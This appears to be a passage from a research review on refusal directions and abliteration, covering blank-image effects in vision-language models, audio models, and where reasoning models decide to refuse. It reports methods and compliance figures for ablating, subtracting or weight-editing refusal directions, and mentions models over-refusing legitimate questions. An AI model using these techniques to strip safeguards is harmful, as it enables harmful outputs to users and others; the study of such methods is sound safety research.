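The effect also depended on the picture's colour, which should not matter. Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black picture than with a white one. This supports the Trento researchers' choice to average over many colours, since a single colour could have given a misleading estimate of the offset.

Among open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-8B refused about 30 points more of the risky-sounding requests when a blank picture was added, a result seen in three separate runs. It refused 86% with the largest blank picture but 54% with an equally long passage of irrelevant text, the same as with no addition, so the length of the input was not the cause. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no clear change. The blank picture made Pixtral-12B less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully from 48% to 81%. LLaVA-1.5-7B also became less safe, by 39 points.

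These differences could explain why two findings seem to conflict. The Trento researchers found that images push activations towards refusal, but Yin and colleagues restored refusal by subtracting the shift that images cause. A blank picture makes two of Yin and colleagues' models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Pixtral-12B, less safe, but makes one of the Trento group's, Qwen3-VL 8B, more cautious. The shift may point towards refusal in some models and away from it in others. This remains a guess, because Zhang and colleagues measured only behaviour.

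A test of abliteration on images therefore needs a blank-image condition. If an edited Qwen3-VL refused harmful pictures less often, the edit might have removed its response to the harm or only the extra caution that any picture causes. Comparing the drop in refusals for harmful pictures with the drop for blank ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Declining a question that the image cannot answer

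A model may decline to say what is inside a closed box because the photograph doesn't show it, not because the request is unsafe. In a study of harmful pictures, a phrase search may count "I cannot determine that from the image" together with safety refusals.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three vision-language models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. A judge sorted the replies into attempted answers, refusals for lack of evidence, refusals on safety grounds and refusals without a clear reason. The researchers also computed a direction from the difference between questions each model had naturally declined and questions it had answered.

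Adding this direction raised total refusal by 1.1 to 15.1 points, depending on the model and the instructions in the prompt. In most conditions, the larger share of the new refusals cited missing evidence. At most 1.1% of replies changed from an answer to a safety refusal. The models still answered all 704 simple requests to describe an image, so the direction did not make them refuse indiscriminately.

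The experiment does not show that evidence refusals and safety refusals have separate directions, because all the questions were harmless. A model that became generally more inclined to refuse would probably cite the missing evidence, since it had no other good reason to refuse. To find out whether the directions are separate, researchers would have to add the evidence direction to borderline harmful requests, or ablate the safety direction and see whether the model starts guessing about things it cannot see.

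*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports the closest such test, which used only text. It estimated directions for three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, a question about something the model could not know, and a harmful request. Each direction came from 64 pairs of prompts that shared a template and differed only in the critical phrase. This pairing avoids much of the difference in topic and style that contaminates an ordinary difference in means, and the resulting directions had larger effects than directions from unrelated sets of prompts.

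On Qwen3-4B, adding or subtracting the direction for one reason for refusing also changed how often the model refused for the other two, while random vectors had no effect. Itai and colleagues conclude that the three directions share a component, and the cosines between them support this. Current evidence therefore suggests that safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge overlap but are not identical, at least in text. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison with images.

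If the overlap extends to vision-language models, abliteration could make them guess more. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) give some indication of this in *When Safety Overrides Vision*. They told models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. They call this instruction a safety constraint, although it has nothing to do with harm. With it, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 32% of the questions in VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, up from none without it. Subtracting a direction for declining reduced this to 9% and raised correct answers from 63% to 81%.

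The researchers take this as evidence that the model could identify the answers before the intervention. That holds for most of the VQA-v2 questions. But on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't there, the same intervention raised correct answers by 27 points and wrong answers by 30. Many of the refusals it removed there had been justified.

### Speech and audio

In audio language models, similarly, a speech encoder feeds a language model that has usually already had safety training. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, ran the experiment that is missing for harmful images, ablating refusal directions in five such models as they processed harmful spoken requests.

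They used 588 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same subject, and a speech synthesiser read them all aloud. Their main measure was the balance between refusing and complying at the first word of the answer:

G = log(probability of a refusal opener / probability of a compliance opener),

where the openers are words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". They ablated one location at a time, which shows where the direction matters but is a weaker intervention than ablation at every layer.

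In Qwen2.5-Omni, G was 6.85 before the intervention, so a refusal opener was about 940 times as likely as a compliance opener. Ablating the direction at one middle layer of the language model lowered G to −0.25, making compliance openers slightly more likely than refusal openers. Ablating the corresponding direction in the projector's output changed G by only −0.013. The other models also showed their largest effects inside the language model.

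The most relevant result for abliteration comes from Foo and Lee, who estimated one direction from spoken requests and another from the same requests as text. Ablating the text direction during spoken requests had 99% of the effect of ablating the speech direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.76, so ablating one removes only about 58% of the other. The part of the speech direction that controls G therefore seems to lie almost entirely in the component it shares with the text direction. Ablating the speech direction during text requests had a weaker effect, 73% of that of the text direction, so refusal of text may also depend on something that the speech estimate misses.

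Changing the first word did not always change the answer. The table covers the four models on which Foo and Lee estimated the direction and tested its effect on G with different categories of harm. The last column is the share of original refusals that became harmful answers.

| Model | G before ablation | Change in G | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
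| Voxtral-Mini | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The ablation moved G by similar amounts in all four models. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started higher, and subtracting the change still leaves their G on the refusal side of zero. This may be why they kept most or all of their refusals, though the subtraction is approximate because the two columns come from separate runs. The fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, fits this explanation less well. Its G should have fallen below zero, but only 24% of its refusals became harmful answers. A complete weight edit might remove more refusals from all five models, because it acts at every layer.

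The size of the effect on G also depends on the harmless examples. Foo and Lee used templates for theirs, while the harmful requests had more natural wording, so the direction partly captured style. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the change in G for Qwen2.5-Omni shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, though it was still far larger than the change at an early layer.

Defences for audio models also draw on text. *SARSteer* (2025), for example, uses text refusal prompts to steer these models towards refusal. Like the Trento method for images, it adds refusal and does not test removing it.

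Spoken requests are a favourable case for transfer because speech carries the same words as text. They are more like a picture of a written request, which models refuse fairly reliably, than like a photograph of something dangerous. Foo and Lee used only synthetic readings of text prompts, so their results do not cover harm that comes from a sound itself. Some evidence suggests that sounds other than words influence refusal less than they should. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio models on harmless requests that seem harmful, and the models refused fewer of them when text also described the background context.

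## The case that reasoning models decide to refuse while they reason

A chat model without a chain of thought has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word, because that word is part of the answer. A reply usually refuses if it begins with "Sorry" and complies if it begins with "Sure". A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, between special markers, and then its answer. It could decide to refuse as it finishes reading the prompt, during the chain, or as it moves from the chain to the answer.

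Every token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the chain of thought can in principle influence the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested how much it does in practice. They found that ablating a refusal direction raised compliance in all four models they studied, but less reliably than in chat models. They also ran two experiments on the reasoning text itself.

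Three of the four models are distilled. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training existing models to imitate about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, its large reasoning model. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from a larger Qwen3 model. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for a model's own attempts. Part of its training also taught it to reason about safety rules.

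### Five chains of thought for every prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, from five safety benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many that they added 500 more borderline prompts for the first experiment. Each model generated five independent chains of thought per prompt and then five answers from each chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. A judge given only the prompt and the answer scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing compliance.

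At the end of the prompt, a model's internal state is the same on every run. Answers to one prompt can differ only because the model picks its later tokens partly at random. If the chain had no influence, answers from the same chain would vary as much as answers from different chains. The researchers therefore compared two quantities:

σ(prompt) = the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt,

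σ(chain) = the standard deviation of the scores from one chain, averaged over the prompt's chains.

Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every answer from one scores 0 while every answer from the other scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the pooled scores but 0 within each chain, so the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model writes. The table gives the averages over all prompts.

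| Model | Mean score | σ(prompt) | σ(chain) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Once GPT-OSS-20B had written a chain of thought, its answers almost always got the same score. The distilled models' scores kept at least half of their variation. Some of that may come from how detailed the compliant answers were, since the score measures more than refusal.

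Part of the reduction in the distilled models could come from sample size alone. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 24 times and complies once by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20. The chain with the one compliant answer has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the other four have a standard deviation of 0, so σ(chain), the average of the five, is 0.08. The measure has dropped by more than half even though the chain had no effect on the answers.

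This cannot explain the 93% reduction in GPT-OSS-20B or the clearest individual cases. If a model refuses between a quarter and three quarters of the time regardless of the chain, the probability that all five outcomes match within each of five chains is below one in a thousand. Yet R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each had at least 32 prompts on which the answers were divided overall but hardly varied within a chain, which means that the chain determined the outcome on those prompts.

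Most prompts are not like this, especially for GPT-OSS-20B, whose σ(prompt) is only 0.045. But low variance cannot show that the model decided before it began to reason. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model may decide during the chain and still reach the same result every time, just as a person who adds the same column of figures five times should get the same total.

### How early the outcome is fixed

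Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the chain the outcome becomes fixed, using 32 of the divided prompts for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. The model then wrote the rest of the chain and an answer ten times from each point. The outcome was still open at that point if the ten scores varied.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply near the start of the chain, in many cases after a single sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole chain. The figures show position as a share of the chain, so one sentence is a larger step in a short chain than in a long one. Any difference in typical chain length between the two models would affect how gradual the fall looks.

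The researchers then gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B only an opening sentence and sampled 15 completions. On a request about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 with an opening in which the model was trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 with one in which someone was asking how to commit it. The two openings restate the request in almost the same words.

The difference between them doesn't look arbitrary, though. In the first, the model treats the problem as its own, while in the second it treats the problem as someone else's request, which it could refuse. The paper lists 28 openings for six prompts, and the nine that describe someone as asking for help all scored 0.07 or less. The other 19 ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. On these prompts the model does decide whether to refuse after it starts writing, but a framing picked partly at random in its first dozen or so words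 often determines the outcome, which makes the process hard to describe as deliberation.

The same openings had similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Every opening that scored above 0.8 on the Llama model scored at least 0.88 on the Qwen model, and the nine that describe someone as asking scored 0.15 or less. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the association from DeepSeek-R1. This is plausible, but they did not test it by trying the openings on DeepSeek-R1 itself or on a model with a different teacher. Another possible explanation is that any language model is more likely to comply after a sentence in which it has already taken up the task.

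### Deliberative alignment and other explanations

OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which its researchers introduced in 2024. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first method to align reasoning models with curated chains of thought. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant written safety policy, and produces a chain of thought and an answer. Developers fine-tune a model on these examples until it can recall the policy and reason about it. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewards safe answers.

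The training is visible in what GPT-OSS-20B writes. In one chain of thought that Yamaguchi and colleagues reproduce, the model names the section of its policy that covers the request, restates the rule and concludes that it must refuse. A model that has learned to compare requests with rules would naturally decide only after making the comparison, which fits the gradual pattern.

The distilled models may also differ because they learned by copying finished chains of reasoning rather than by being rewarded for reasoning that led to good answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that these models may have picked up the form of deliberation without its full function. DeepSeek also documents no safety training for its distilled models, so they may have had little training in weighing whether to comply with a request.

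These explanations are difficult to separate with only two models, and a distilled model can also be deliberatively aligned. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes training weaker models on policy-based reasoning chains from a stronger one. Training Llama 3.1 8B on such chains and repeating the sentence experiment would show whether policy-based reasoning produces the gradual pattern even in a distilled model. Testing Qwen3-8B would also help, since it is distilled but refuses more often than the DeepSeek models. The researchers report no sentence-by-sentence results for it.

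The models also differ in size, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. Size seems a weaker explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Each model had its own set of 32 prompts, which is a more serious problem than the sample size. The published examples for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are plainly harmful requests about identity theft and disinformation, while those for GPT-OSS-20B include a request for a post arguing against surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B refuses plainly harmful requests so consistently that mostly borderline ones could qualify, and any model would probably take longer to decide on those. The contrast between the models is only suggestive without a comparison on shared prompts.

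### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning starts

The strongest evidence for an early decision comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026). They trained a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the first token of the chain, whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. Given one refused and one answered prompt, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe given only the first word did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

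The outcome also changed little later in the reasoning. When Ri and colleagues cut chains off after 20% of their length and sampled eight answers from each, the answers mostly agreed. Only 15% to 34% of chains switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, and 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final answer.

These results conflict less with the variance experiment than they seem to. The probe compares different prompts, and it could predict which ones a model will tend to refuse even if the model decides while it reasons. When a model refuses the same prompt in two chains out of five, its state at the end of the prompt is identical in all five, so no probe applied there could predict which two will end in refusal. An outcome that is fixed after a fifth of the chain may still have been open when the chain began.

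Ri and colleagues also compared each model's usual outcome with and without reasoning. The outcome differed for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

They also partly tested deliberative alignment. *STAR-1* (2025) is a public set of 1,000 training examples that pair requests with policy-based reasoning. After training on STAR-1 or a similar dataset, models' outcomes were harder to predict from the first token, but their reasoning contained about as many influential changes of stance as before. Learning to imitate policy-based reasoning therefore did not clearly add deliberation. Deliberation may depend on reinforcement learning, which GPT-OSS-20B had and these examples do not provide.

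A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the outcome changes. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that supplied reasoning could turn GPT-OSS-20B's compliance into refusal and, less reliably, its refusal into compliance. The tests covered only seven and ten requests. They show that the outcome can still change after the prompt ends, but not how often the model's own reasoning changes it.

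Research on tool use favours the view that models decide before they reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from activations before any reasoning whether a model would call an external tool. Steering those activations changed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases at the strongest settings, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning. Refusal may work similarly, but these experiments did not test it.

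### Following the refusal signal along the chain

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, recorded activations after each sentence of a chain of thought and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be safe. After 20 sentences, a probe could predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later. On s1.1-7B, a small distilled model, the probe clearly outperformed classifiers that read the text. Its advantage was smaller on the two DeepSeek models, and on one of them, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text classifier did better on one of the two measures.

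Two other studies disagree about where these DeepSeek models lose the refusal signal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took refusal vectors from ordinary chat models and measured how far the distilled models' activations extended along them. The signal was similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful prompt, but it dropped in the distilled models at the first token they wrote. The drop was large in the Llama model and small in the 7B Qwen model.

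The drop may not represent a decision. At that point a chat model is about to write a refusal, while a distilled model is about to write something like "Okay", even in chains that end in refusal. The intervention in the same study is better evidence that the start of the chain matters. Making the chain begin with a single safety-related word cut the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 37.4% to 4.5% on the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the Qwen model.

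Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to separate refusals of harmful prompts from ordinary replies, then applied it at every token position. In poorly aligned models, including both DeepSeek models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and fell abruptly over the last few tokens, where the model ends its reasoning. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3 and Phi-4 showed little or no fall.

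The two studies probably measure different things. All the refusals used to train the second probe involved harmful prompts, so a high score during the chain could mean that the model recognised harm, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues found to be separate from refusal. A late drop in the score could also reflect an earlier decision. When the first sentence determines the outcome, as it often did for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it also determines whether the model will abandon refusal at the end.

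Yin, Leong and colleagues traced the fall to particular attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block. They passed each head's contribution at the end of the chain through the probe by itself:

s = w·h + b,

where h is what the head adds to the residual stream, and w and b are the probe's weights and offset. A low s means that the head pushes away from refusal. Only a small share of heads did so strongly, mostly in the deeper layers. Disabling the strongest 3% reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%, from about 32% on one benchmark. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads with the opposite role, mostly in lower layers. With reasoning switched off, they attend to the empty space where the chain would be and support refusal.

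Disabling heads can also damage a model's writing, and a judge may count a garbled answer as safe, so Yin, Leong and colleagues limited the number they disabled. They also tried cutting the reasoning short and making the models answer immediately, without disabling any heads. The fall became smaller and the models refused more often, so the later reasoning contributed to the loss of refusal in these models.

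## Whether the edit removes refusals reached during reasoning

A weight edit applies at every token of the prompt, reasoning and answer. If every refusal depends on the direction the edit removes, the edit should work whether a refusal forms early or late in the chain of thought. But a reasoning model may use one direction as it finishes reading the prompt and another while it reasons, and removing the first could leave the second intact.

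### Ablating two directions in four models

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on the same four models they had used to study where refusals form. They set aside 487 of their 1,946 prompts for testing and used the rest to compute two directions, each the difference in mean activations between refused and answered cases. The prompt direction uses activations averaged over the fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reasoning, while the reasoning direction uses activations averaged over the whole chain of thought.

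A prompt went into the refused group if at least 80% of its answers scored below 0.2, and into the answered group if at least 80% scored above 0.8. For the reasoning direction, all five answers from a chain had to fall on the same side. Both groups came from one collection of harmful and borderline prompts, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. Using one collection isolates refusal better, although the refused group probably still had more plainly harmful prompts.

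The researchers then ablated each direction at every layer and token. Their main test used 24 prompts that all four unedited models refused every time, with up to 25 responses per prompt. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, the measure behind their other experiments:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

Refusal is 1 if the judge finds an explicit refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Unfinished responses score 0.

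| Model | Reasoning direction: mean score (SD) | Estimated compliance | Prompt direction: mean score (SD) | Estimated compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 (0.28) | 91% | 0.29 (0.42) | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 (0.40) | 76% | 0.82 (0.32) | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 (0.48) | 52% | 0.60 (0.44) | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 (0.46) | 56% | 0.56 (0.49) | 57% |

The compliance columns are rough estimates from the mean *m* and the standard deviation (SD). If a share *p* of responses comply and all get the same score, while the rest get 0, then

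p = m² / (m² + SD²).

In every case, the compliant responses would need to score about 0.9 or more. The wide spreads therefore suggest that the ablated models mostly either complied fully or refused, and that a mean near 0.5 reflects a mix of the two rather than many half-helpful answers.

The choice of direction made a large difference on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and a much smaller one on the other models. With only 24 prompts, the standard error of a mean could be as high as 0.1, so the smaller gaps between directions may be noise.

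GPT-OSS-20B scored about the same with either direction ablated, but for different reasons. With the prompt direction ablated, 39.9% of its responses never finished, in some cases because the chain of thought looped or turned to gibberish. That rate was 2.4% before the ablation and at most 4.1% for every other combination of model and direction. Unfinished responses count as 0, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94 (0.562 / 0.601), which means the ablation removed nearly all refusal from them. With the reasoning direction ablated, almost all the responses finished, but they averaged only 0.54.

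The results on all 487 test prompts look much stronger. The table counts a prompt as refused if its mean score is below 0.4.

| Model | Refused before ablation | Reasoning direction ablated (share of refusals removed) | Prompt direction ablated (share of refusals removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% (99%) | 10.1% (74%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% (87%) | 4.1% (86%) |
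| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% (88%) | 8.5% (86%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% (96%) | 7.0% (93%) |

By this measure, ablating the reasoning direction removed 87% to 99% of refusals, and ablating the prompt direction removed 74% to 93%. The measure can overstate removal, because a prompt that gets 10 fully compliant answers and 15 refusals has a mean of 0.4 and no longer counts as refused. This helps explain how GPT-OSS-20B could refuse only 3.5% of the full set and still refuse in many of its responses to the 24 hardest prompts.

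The two directions generally have low cosine similarity, so Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that several directions contribute to refusal. Low similarity also means that ablating one direction should leave most of the other in place. Yet on three of the models, ablating either one removed a large share of refusals, so refusal may need both directions at once. The researchers do not report ablating both together, which would show whether the refusals that survive one ablation depend on the other direction.

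They also conclude that ablation is less reliable on reasoning models than on chat models. They ran no chat model on the same prompts, so the comparison relies on published results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ablation removed nearly all refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, the chat model in the family from which DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ablating the reasoning direction came fairly close to that result on the distilled model. The conclusion fits Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B better. Even there, the scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each direction by trying candidates on part of the test set.

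### Keeping, removing or rewriting the reasoning

Ablation can show that refusal disappears, but not how much of the change passes through the reasoning text. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect that passes through the reasoning text from the rest, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed a direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on 100 harmless instructions from its mean activation on 100 harmful requests that it refused. They took these activations either at the last token of the prompt or at the token that closes the reasoning. They then steered the model away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of this direction at every token.

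The researchers tested the model on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Without steering, the model refused all of them. The researchers varied the steering and the reasoning the model answered from.

| Reasoning in place when the model answers | Direction subtracted | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | From end of prompt | 39% |
| Original | From end of reasoning | 43% |
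| None | From end of prompt | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | From end of prompt | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | None | 48% |

When the original reasoning is kept, steering can affect only the step from the finished reasoning to the answer. In most cases the model still refused. The paper shows two examples of compliance in this condition, and in both the reasoning already works through the task. Both open with the "I'm trying to figure out how" framing that often led to compliance in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. Steering may have worked mainly where the original reasoning was already close to compliance, though two examples are weak evidence for this.

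Removing the reasoning raised compliance from 39% to 70%, so the original text seems to have sustained the refusal for roughly a third of the requests. However, the researchers do not report how often the model complies with neither reasoning nor steering, so the 70% could include some compliance that steering did not cause. That share is unlikely to be large, since Yin, Leong and colleagues' poorly aligned models refused more often when made to answer immediately, and *When Thinking Backfires* linked an empty reasoning block to refusal. The 70% may even understate how much compliance steering can produce when no reasoning text supports refusal.

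When the model rewrote its reasoning under steering, the intervention could affect both the reasoning and the answer, and the model complied with 94% of the requests. In the last condition, the researchers tested the text alone by giving the unsteered model the reasoning it had written under steering, and it complied with 48%. The chain of thought therefore produces much of the effect by itself, and anyone could read that text or paste it into another prompt.

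Steering alone gave 39%, and rewritten reasoning alone gave 48%. If these were independent chances of overcoming a refusal, together they would give

1 − (1 − 0.39)(1 − 0.48) = 0.68.

The actual figure was 94%, which means many requests needed both changes. Suppose the activations and the text each contribute 4 towards refusal, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 3. Removing one contribution still leaves a total of 4, so the model stops refusing only when both are removed.

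With 100 requests, a figure near 40% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so the difference between 39% and 43% could easily be chance. The steering results also varied by layer, and the researchers report the best result in the fixed-reasoning condition. These problems probably don't explain the large gaps, but those gaps come from one model.

### Does reasoning protect a model from a permanent edit?

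Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust against interventions on activations alone, because the chain of thought can rebuild the refusal. Judging by their own results, this conclusion seems wrong for a weight edit.

In ordinary use, an edited model writes its own reasoning, with the edit acting on every token, rather than answering from reasoning its unedited version wrote. The closest condition to this is therefore the one in which the model rewrote its reasoning under steering, where compliance was 94%. The researchers note that this matches what steering usually achieves on chat models. It is also higher than the 70% they got with no reasoning, which suggests that the chain of thought made the intervention more effective on this model.

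The reported robustness of refusals does apply when an intervention begins after the model has finished reasoning. If the reasoning already refuses, steering only the answer will often fail. But a person with the weights can intervene before the reasoning starts.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* supports the same point by testing whether adding a harm-detection direction could restore refusal in the multilingual reasoning model Sarvam-30B. When the direction was added during a single step of computation, the effect faded before it reached the output. Adding it at every step while the model wrote made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 4% of benign ones and about 13% for a random direction of the same size. The experiment shows how much an intervention can gain by acting throughout the response, but because it only added refusal, it doesn't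 show that removal would work as well.

Reasoning does not reliably protect unedited models either. Ri and colleagues found that when reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too readily. If reasoning offers any protection against an edit, that protection is most plausible in GPT-OSS-20B.

Yang, Meier and colleagues suggest a defence that detects the refusal signal in the activations and suppresses the chain of thought, so that reasoning cannot overturn the refusal. In their experiment, this would have reduced compliance from 94% to 70%. The defence would also require control over how the model runs, which developers give up when they publish the weights.

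The 94% figure still can't be used to predict how an abliterated model would behave, because the researchers subtracted a direction instead of ablating it and tested no edited weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues used ablation on the same model, and the effect was far weaker with the prompt direction.

### Why one model gives both 0.29 and 94%

One figure is the mean score of up to 25 sampled responses per prompt, and the other is the percentage of prompts that got a compliant response when the model always picked its most likely next token. The scores suggest that about a third of the sampled responses complied, so reporting a mean score rather than a percentage cannot fully explain the gap between the figures.

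The judges also differ. Yang, Meier and colleagues used a safety classifier that agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses. One response that they present as compliant lists some general methods and then recommends ethical alternatives, which StrongREJECT would probably score well below 1. Such disagreement could explain some of the difference, though probably not most of it.

The selection of prompts favours the higher figure. The 24 prompts in the ablation test were chosen because every model refused them in every response, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which refused only 29.8% of the full test set. The JailbreakBench requests had to fail only once on one model. On the full set of 487 prompts, ablating the prompt direction removed 74% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's refusals, which is closer to the steering result.

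Ablation and subtraction can also have different effects when they use the same direction. Suppose refused requests average 4 along a direction, answered ones average −6, and the model refuses anything above −1. Ablation sets the value to 0, so the model still refuses. Subtracting the full difference of 10 moves a typical refused request to −6, the average for answered requests.

When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the reasoning direction on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the same 24 prompts and the same judge, the mean score was 0.89. Hard prompts, strict scoring and the use of ablation are therefore not enough on their own to keep compliance low. The most likely cause is the particular prompt direction they used on this model.

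Yamaguchi and colleagues computed their direction by comparing refused and answered prompts that were all harmful or borderline. Yang, Meier and colleagues compared refused requests with harmless ones, so their direction probably also includes the model's recognition of harm, and subtracting it may cause the rest of the network to process a harmful request as an ordinary one. They also took activations from a single token, while Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged over several. Yamaguchi and colleagues' direction may isolate refusal better but be less effective at removing it, at least by ablation.

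Neither study tested the other's direction or operation. Ablating Yang, Meier and colleagues' direction on the 24 prompts, and subtracting the other group's direction on them, would show whether the direction estimate or the operation matters more. The first test is the relevant one for weight editing, because a weight edit can reproduce ablation.

### Saved edits in models that reason

There are few tests of saved edits with reasoning switched on. Young's large comparison measured both refusals and capabilities with reasoning disabled, so it doesn't show whether the edits still work when a model reasons first. For vision-language models with a thinking mode, the closest evidence comes from silencing neurons in a running model.

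Yamaguchi and colleagues treat run-time ablation and weight orthogonalization as interchangeable, which is correct when the edit is complete and the model's blocks write directly into the residual stream. For GPT-OSS-20B, they describe orthogonalizing the weights. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, they edited each expert's matrices separately, using the same direction.

The most detailed results from a saved edit are in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a model that would answer soldiers' questions about weapons and terrorism, so they abliterated EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of GPT-OSS-20B, and tested it on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The share of questions answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while the model still refused 29.0%.

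The military questions are legitimate ones that the model had refused too readily, and these refusals may be easier to remove than refusals of requests with obvious criminal intent. The same edit left the model refusing 57% of the general harmful prompts used to tune it, down from roughly 95%. A stronger edit cut that to 10% and raised the share of military questions answered to 93.1%. Even stronger edits lowered the share answered to as little as 82.7%, as the model's general performance deteriorated.

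A saved edit can remove most refusals from a model that reasons, including one trained to reason about safety rules, but this took a much larger disturbance than on a chat model. The editing tool estimates disturbance from how far the edit shifts the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts. At a value of about 0.1, an abliterated Gemma 3 12B refused 7% of the tuning prompts, while EdgeRunner 20B still refused more than 90% and reached 7% only at 1.76. The two models come from different families. The two values also may not be comparable, because Young describes the tool's measure as covering only the first token of a response, and in a reasoning model that token may belong to the chain of thought.

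Reblitz-Richardson reached a more negative conclusion about GPT-OSS-20B itself. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned 4% of the model's refusals into coherent compliance, and ablating one taken from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole reasoning chain removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

This conflicts with the result from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who also averaged over the chain to get their reasoning direction. In their test, more than half of GPT-OSS-20B's responses appear to have complied, and only 4.1% failed to finish. The disagreement could come from how much of the model was edited. Reblitz-Richardson's edit to chat models in the same study changed the matrices of only one layer. If the GPT-OSS-20B test did the same, its edit was much weaker than ablation at every layer. The groups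 also computed their directions from different prompts and handled incoherent answers differently.

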